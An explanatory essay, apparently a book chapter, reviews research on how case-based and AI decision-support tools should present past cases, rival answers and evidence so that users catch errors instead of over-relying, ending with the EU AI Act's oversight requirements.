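If a tool can show only one supporting case, the nearest neighbour may be the wrong choice. *Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues, 2004) proposed choosing a case between the new case and the decision boundary, the line where the answer changes.

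*KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) illustrates the idea with a drink-driving example. A system predicts that a man who has drunk six units of alcohol is over the limit. The library contains cases of three other men who weighed the same, drank for the same length of time and ate the same meal.

| Past case | Units drunk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 7 | Over the limit |
| Case nearer the boundary | 4 | Over the limit |
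| Contrasting case | 3 | Under the limit |

The man who drank seven units is the most similar, but he drank more, so his result doesn't settle whether six is too many. The man who drank four is less similar, but his result gives a stronger reason, because if four units put him over the limit, six should do the same to the new drinker. This is the *a fortiori* reasoning in Horty's result model. The contrasting case shows that the answer changes somewhere between three and four units, so a small error in counting the new man's drinks wouldn't matter.

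Cummins and Bridge describe a test in which an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary over the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. But the method that Doyle and colleagues used to find cases nearer the boundary needed someone to specify, for each feature and each answer, how useful a given difference would be.

Cummins and Bridge therefore looked for a method that needed only an ordinary similarity measure. The simplest version finds the past case nearest to the new one that has a different answer from the one predicted. Then, among the cases with the predicted answer, it picks the one most similar to that past case. They tried this on records of 127 drinkers whom researchers had breathalysed in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005. Thirty staff and students compared pairs of past cases and chose the one that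 better convinced them of a prediction. When one case came from the simple method and the other from the hand-designed one, 27 people preferred the simple method's case, two preferred the other and one had no preference.

The participants saw only correct predictions, so the experiment can't show whether cases near the boundary would also convince them of wrong ones. Cummins and Bridge say they aim to convince the user. For someone testing a prediction, a boundary case is useful only if the relevant differences all support the same answer. A past drinker who weighed more and drank less than the new one may still have been over the limit because he had eaten less. The tool should then point out the smaller meal, since it weakens the comparison.

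Cases near a boundary are also more likely to contain mistakes. If someone recorded four units for a man who had drunk eight, his case would look like a perfect boundary case.

A single supporting case can also hide a close decision. Cummins and Bridge imagine a system in which the three nearest cases vote, weighted by their similarity to the new case. Two drinkers who were over the limit have a similarity of 0.4 each, and one who was under it has 0.75. The system predicts "over the limit" by 0.80 to 0.75, although the most similar drinker was under it. Cummins and Bridge suggest showing a case for each answer when the vote is this close.

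### Cases with rival answers

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested the effect of showing people cases with rival answers. Sixty people without special training judged whether an AI had named the right species in photographs of birds. For each photograph, 33 saw five examples of the species the AI had named. The other 27 saw the most similar example from each of the five species the AI ranked most likely.

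| | Five examples of the named species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right answers accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| All judgements correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only examples of the named species rarely noticed a mistake, probably because the wrong species often looked very similar to the right one. Seeing examples of rival species as well more than doubled the share of mistakes people caught, but also led them to reject more right answers.

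The rival examples led to higher overall accuracy because the researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers. In the full set of test photographs, the AI was right 88.6% of the time. If people accepted and rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates across that full set, they would be right about 83% of the time with examples of the named species and 76% with rival examples. Rival examples would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 71% of the time.

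At 88.6% accuracy, rival examples would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may well be true for a diagnosis. However, people might behave differently when mistakes are rarer, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from false balance. Five pictures of equal size can make five species look equally plausible, even if the AI gave four of them very low probabilities. A medical tool could do the same by showing one patient with a common illness beside one with a rare illness. If 19 of the 20 most similar patients had the common illness, the doctor should also see that figure. The contrasting case should be the most similar one with a different answer. A distant one, like those in the persuasive displays Liu and colleagues tested, makes the predicted answer look better than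 it is. The mix of past answers on a screen can also shift a decision, as it did with the harsh sentencing lists.

### Showing the differences

Cunningham and Nugent (2009) warn in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that users may not see why a past case is relevant. One remedy is to add a few words about the case. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* describes a tool for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, that could explain why a past case was suitable and mention aspects that might not be. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) report a clinical evaluation of a bronchiolitis system that combined past cases, explanatory text and a confidence estimate. They found that the explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. However, doctors can find an explanation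 useful without catching more errors.

Property valuers put a price on each difference between a past sale and the house being valued. Suppose a similar house sold for $500,000. The house being valued is 500 square feet larger, which adds $35,000, but its build quality is two grades lower, which takes off $60,000. The adjusted price is $475,000. A client who thinks the $60,000 deduction is too large can challenge it without rejecting the whole comparison.

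*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar AI tool. It changes the past house into the new one in small steps and shows how the AI's estimate changes at each step. This accounts for the way an extra 500 square feet may be worth more in some houses than in others. In an experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries. Those who saw the stepwise adjustments made smaller errors than those who saw unadjusted cases. People who saw simpler, straight-line adjustments did no better than people who saw none, so a table of differences isn't enough to improve decisions if the adjustments are crude.

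It is less clear whether people checked the steps. By the last step, the past house has all the features of the new one, so its adjusted price is close to the AI's prediction, and anyone who copied that price would do about as well as the AI. In an earlier, smaller study, one participant became convinced of the adjusted prices after they did well in a few practice cases, and then felt "lazy looking at the expanded table", although it was still available.

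An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging tools that explain predictions by comparing a scan with typical examples, found only one study that tested such explanations with clinicians. Ten clinicians in that study, by Nicolson and colleagues, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans. A model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanations raised their confidence but did not significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse.

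### How much to show

More cases give the user more to compare but take longer to read, as the 28 skin images in the study by Tschandl and Rinner did. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people made fewer errors when they saw two past cases instead of one. Errors stayed low with three cases and rose again with four. The best number will vary with the task, but a designer could sensibly start by testing two or three.

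Long records cause the same problem. Cummins and Bridge noticed that an expert had difficulty judging cases with 14 features. A tool can hide the less important features, but if it chooses them by their weight in the similarity score, it may hide one that matters, such as a milk allergy. It would be safer to list the differences between the cases first and collapse the matches, since people tend to notice matches without help. Where the old record has no entry, the tool should print "not recorded", because omitting the field gives users no reminder to ask about it.

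### When no stored case is close

A search for the nearest neighbour always finds one, even if nothing in the library is much like the new case. The program can also substitute a different kind of case without telling the user. When Cummins and Bridge tested three versions of their method, the programs failed to find a suitable boundary case for 20% to 41% of drinkers and used the nearest neighbour instead. A user who expected an *a fortiori* argument could easily mistake the substitute for one.

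A tool could instead report that it found no close case. A large total adjustment is one possible warning sign. A property professional told Zhang and colleagues that a very large adjustment suggests the houses "are not similar enough". Users can conclude less from the absence of a warning, because the tomato tart scored 0.8 out of 1 but would have made Elana ill.

### Mistakes and gaps in the library

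When people copy an old answer and store the result as a new case, several past cases that agree may provide no more evidence than one. A medical tool could make this visible by recording which earlier cases each doctor saw before deciding, and by marking answers that no test or later outcome has confirmed.

Wrong records can also mislead a language model. Yao and colleagues propose that organisations test their systems by changing the recorded decisions on past cases and, separately, the facts of those cases. If only the recorded decisions affect the model's answers, the organisation should start by checking them. If the facts also lead to wrong answers, correcting the decisions won't be enough.

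Some outcomes are missing because of the original decision. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends them money, so its library can include many loans that failed but can't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Showing failures beside successes won't correct this. The tool can at least label rejected applications "outcome unknown" instead of counting them as correct rejections.

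A library can also contain too few people from one group. Suppose 2% of a hospital's records come from a group in whom a disease usually causes different symptoms, and the similarity score ignores group membership. If the search picks five patients without favouring either group, there is about a 90% chance that none will come from that 2%. A doctor treating someone from the group would see five close matches and no sign that the most relevant patients were missing.

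Removing incomplete records can widen such gaps. Cummins and Bridge left out nine of their 136 drinkers because of missing information, which probably did little harm in a small experiment. A hospital that did the same might lose many emergency patients, whose records are more likely to be incomplete. Before relying on a search, the doctor could check how many patients in the database share the characteristic that matters. If there are only three, the doctor can read all three records, including any ranked too low on similarity to be shown.

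## Deciding when to show the old answer, and what to ask of the user

When a retrieval tool puts the old answer at the top of the screen, the user reads everything below as an argument for or against that answer, even if the tool has found good past cases and listed how they differ from the new one. Designers can avoid this by choosing when the old answer appears and what the user must do before accepting it.

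Suppose a man of 68 comes to a clinic with sudden pain and swelling in his big toe. The clinic's tool finds a 65-year-old with the same symptoms, who had gout and recovered on naproxen, a common anti-inflammatory drug. The new patient has kidney disease, which naproxen can make worse, but his doctor hasn't looked at his kidney tests lately. Both patients are invented. The tool could handle the next few minutes in at least four ways:

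- The doctor answers first. She enters a diagnosis and a treatment, then sees the past case and can change her mind.
- The old answer stays hidden until she has compared the cases. She sees the past patient's symptoms, tests and history, and marks what matches. Only then does the tool reveal the naproxen.
- She must name a difference. The whole record is visible, but she can't accept its answer until she has entered a difference between the patients and decided whether it matters.
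- She tests her own idea. She picks a treatment, and the tool lists evidence for and against it. She can do the same for other treatments, and the tool recommends none of them.

The experiments below mostly tested advice from an AI system, so applying them to past cases is an inference.

### Answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to lower the carbohydrates in photographed meals by choosing one ingredient to remove and another to replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing a different one.

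Three designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, made people think before they saw the AI's suggestion. People had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table compares these designs with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with having no AI.

| Chose the right ingredient to remove | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
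| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. People using the forcing designs still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

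Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing designs must have lowered accuracy on the other meals, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages.

User ratings do not clearly show that these designs are unpopular, though researchers often describe them that way. People found them more complex than immediate suggestions. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, people rated these designs 3.62 out of 5 and immediate suggestions 3.78, but the difference was not significant. However, the people who most liked a system tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chose a tool by asking doctors which one they enjoyed using could therefore pick the wrong one.

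Asking the user to answer first can also fail. The doctor in the clinic might well write "gout, naproxen" herself. The past case's answer would then match hers, and she would have no reason to look again.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that tools for important decisions should usually stop making recommendations. He imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI.

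In his example, a tool narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. The doctor picks one, basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then test another diagnosis.

Miller suggests that similar past cases could be part of the evidence. A patient who recovered on naproxen would count as evidence for naproxen, and one whose kidneys got worse on it would count as evidence against it.

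Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller thinks his approach suits infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, but he admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

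Two experiments on the approach had different results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. A model's predictions were wrong for half the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence on it | 74% | 18% |
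| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices made better estimates overall than either other group, and took no longer. But whether this design helps depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction, it made people 21 percentage points less likely to agree with a wrong prediction and 7 points more likely to disagree with a right one. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price, the design would reduce accuracy with a model that is right more than about 76% of the time.

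*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from letting people open evidence for and against. In the experiment, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared error, so lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. People who could open the evidence scored 0.230, people with no help 0.200, and people who saw only a recommendation 0.173. The differences were not statistically significant. With four estimates per person, the scores were noisy, and the model itself scored only 0.178.

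The model's accuracy may help explain the disagreement, although the tasks were different. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, or 75%. Judging by the figures from Le and colleagues, withholding a prediction stops helping at about that level of accuracy.

Evidence can also mislead users when the system makes no recommendation. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the right answer was high.

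### Hiding the old answer, or asking for a difference

The middle row of the table is the closest evidence here on hiding an old answer. People were better at resisting wrong predictions when they couldn't see them, but they also disagreed with 41% of the right ones. Many ignored the evidence they were shown, probably because it was hard to interpret without knowing which price it referred to.

A past patient's record should be easier to understand with the treatment hidden, because the symptoms and tests make sense without it. Hiding the treatment could also keep it from influencing the comparison with the new patient. The tool would have to hide later notes too, since a note like "tolerated naproxen well" reveals the treatment.

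Asking the doctor to name a difference between the two patients could counter people's habit of listing mostly similarities. But any two patients differ, so a doctor could meet this requirement by typing "three years older". A better question, adapted from the training exercise, is "What would make this treatment wrong for this patient, and have you checked it?"

None of the experiments described here tested this requirement with past cases, and it may not much help people who don't know which differences matter.

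### What the pilots overlooked

Professionals can also miss something important when a recommendation comes first. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots choose alternative airports in a flight simulator, in four groups of eight. One group had no AI, and another had recommendations. The third had hints about problems at nearby airports, and these hints were also visible during normal flight. The fourth had the same hints, followed by recommendations in an emergency.

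In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, which is close and has good connections. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and the AI did not account for traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

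The relative risk for recommendations is the share of pilots who made this mistake with them divided by the share who made it with no AI:

(6 ÷ 8) ÷ (1 ÷ 8) = 6

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to a far higher one. The interval is this wide because only one pilot in the group without AI overlooked the traffic. If one more had, the relative risk would have been 3.

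The researchers also used Fisher's exact test, which works better for such small groups. The one-sided p-value, which counts only results in the direction they expected, was 0.02, and the two-sided value was about 0.04. But they compared three AI versions with no AI, and a strict correction for three tests would leave the result just short of significance. Recommendations probably made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

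The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Some participants suggested showing the recommendation only after the pilot has decided. One captain compared this to working with a first officer, who may simply agree if the captain names a favourite airport first.

The hints could also mislead pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and some pilots leaned towards Hanover even though they knew the runways were safe. A retrieval tool that highlights every difference in red could similarly discourage users from following a good precedent.

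### Reasons written by a language model

Many tools could have a language model write the comparison. It might write, "The past patient had healthy kidneys, but this patient's last kidney test was 14 months ago." That would point the doctor to the fact she needs to check. It might instead write, "Both patients have sudden pain in the big toe, and naproxen is a standard treatment for gout." Both statements are true, but she could copy them into her notes without comparing the two patients.

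In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured how written explanations affect people's use of evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false. The model was wrong about half of them. People could open two documents on the same screen, then either use the verdict or ask for more research.

Among people who saw no written explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 57% of those who saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but they did no measurable harm. People accepted wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and the explanations made no significant difference to reliance. Some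 participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people opened links to outside sources. A retrieval tool should therefore show the old record beside the written comparison rather than behind a link. The user needs the record because an explanation can be persuasive and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision, as Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

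A language model can also comment on the user's written reasons. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with direct recommendations. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, revised an invented client's portfolio twice. In one round, they wrote down their plan and reasons, and a language model inserted comments. In the other, it recommended funds to buy or sell.

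People stayed more in charge when the AI gave comments than when it gave recommendations. With comments, 23% of their trades departed from their own plan, while 45% of trades in the recommendation round came from the AI. Writing and revising a plan took 17.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 minutes for the recommendation round. Portfolios were slightly more varied by country with comments, but the group was small and the researchers did no significance tests. Participants split evenly over which version they preferred.

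*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) provides the best evidence here that machine-written objections can help. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, first alone and then with an AI's answer. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants also saw a language model's reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong.

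When only people whose trust was above 8 saw these objections, over-reliance at those moments fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. Showing the objections every time helped less, and in one version of the science task, highly trusting people did worse than if they had seen none. Each group of doctors had only 20 people. The objections were to an AI's prediction, whereas an objection to a past case would have to identify a difference between two particular patients.

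### One patient from start to finish

The table takes the man with gout through an interaction that combines these designs.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The doctor enters "gout, naproxen" before she sees a past case. | Buçinca and colleagues tested this order with AI suggestions. |
| 2 | The tool shows the past patient's record without the treatment. His kidney function was normal, and the new patient's last test was 14 months ago. | Le and colleagues hid predictions, but not old answers. |
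| 3 | The tool asks what would make naproxen wrong for this patient. She writes "poor kidney function" and orders a blood test. | Inferred |
| 4 | The tool reveals that the past patient took naproxen. It also shows a gout patient with kidney disease who took a steroid. | Inferred, partly from the experiment with rival bird species |
| 5 | She reads the evidence for and against each drug. | Two experiments, with conflicting results |
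| 6 | The blood test shows poor kidney function. She keeps the diagnosis, prescribes a short course of steroids and records why. | Inferred |

The first step did not help, because the doctor's answer matched the old one. The third step prevented the mistake, although it has the least evidence behind it. It worked because she knew that naproxen can harm the kidneys and because the tool made her check a fact. If she had typed "three years older", she could still have prescribed the naproxen.

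Evidence for the separate steps does not show that the whole sequence works. For example, a doctor who has spent two minutes comparing records may rush the next question.

### How the checks can fail

People soon learn what a compulsory text box will accept. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day could type "age differs" for each of them, and the record would show 30 completed comparisons. Rejecting very short answers would mostly produce longer boilerplate. It would be more useful to ask for a test result or another fact the doctor has to look up, and to have a colleague read a few of the answers each month.

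Fatigue can also weaken a check that works at first. In Kornowicz's experiment, 37% of the people who could open the evidence did not do so every time, even though they had only four decisions to make and were offered a bonus for accuracy. A doctor at the end of a long shift has more reason to skip the evidence.

In urgent work, the delay can do harm. The pilots also had to respond to a passenger's heart attack over the sea. Those who had seen hints during normal flight and then got a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who got only the recommendation, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many had already planned where to land in an emergency, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan. A hospital could similarly ask about kidney disease when it admits a patient, rather than when a doctor is about to prescribe.

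Results from Buçinca and colleagues and from Le and colleagues suggest that checks also lead people to reject good precedents. A tool that records only the bad answers its users reject will miss these mistakes, so its owners should also follow up a sample of rejected answers to see how many would have been right.

### Saving the checks for cases that need them

A tool can require a full check only when a mistake would have serious consequences or the match is doubtful. The earlier cost-benefit example shows why this could work better than checking every case. Suppose again that 10 of 100 old answers are wrong, and that a check catches 70% of wrong answers but overturns 5% of right ones. Suppose also that the tool flags 20 cases, including 7 of the 10 with wrong answers, and that each check takes three minutes.

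| Cases checked | Wrong answers caught | Right answers overturned | Net gain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 hours |
| The 20 flagged cases | 4.9 | 0.65 | 4.25 | 1 hour |
| 20 cases chosen at random | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 hour |

Checking only the flagged cases leaves more answers right overall than checking every case, because it puts fewer right answers at risk of being rejected. But it misses about two wrong answers that a full check would catch. If accepting a wrong answer is at least twice as bad as rejecting a right one, checking every case prevents more harm, provided there is time.

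The benefit depends on good flags, and a low similarity score is not enough on its own. The tool could also flag a case when

- the treatment or decision would be hard to reverse
- a fact that could change the answer is missing or out of date in either record
- the most similar cases have different answers
- the user's first answer differs from the old one.

The man with gout would meet the second condition because of his old kidney test. The tool should also request full checks on a few unflagged cases chosen at random. Otherwise, users may take the absence of a flag as approval, and nobody will find out which problems go unflagged.

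Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest the user's trust as another trigger. In their study, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. A ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced over-reliance among people answering science questions. But the researchers couldn't predict trust well enough from people's behaviour, so they had to ask about it, and few doctors would want to answer that question after every patient.

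### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

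The article prescribes none of the four designs. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning, but Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after learning about automation bias. A tool that makes the user check a decisive fact would better serve the article's purpose.

These rules do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk obligations were due to start. According to the law firm Garrigues, those obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

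Annex III also includes AI that helps judges research the law and apply it to the facts of a case, so a court's precedent tool could fall under the earlier date. The later date applies to many medical tools, because medical devices are regulated products. Some retrieval tools may fall outside the high-risk rules, because the Act exempts certain Annex III systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment. The provider of a tool that finds past cases and leaves the decision to a person might claim that exemption, even though users may still copy the old answer.
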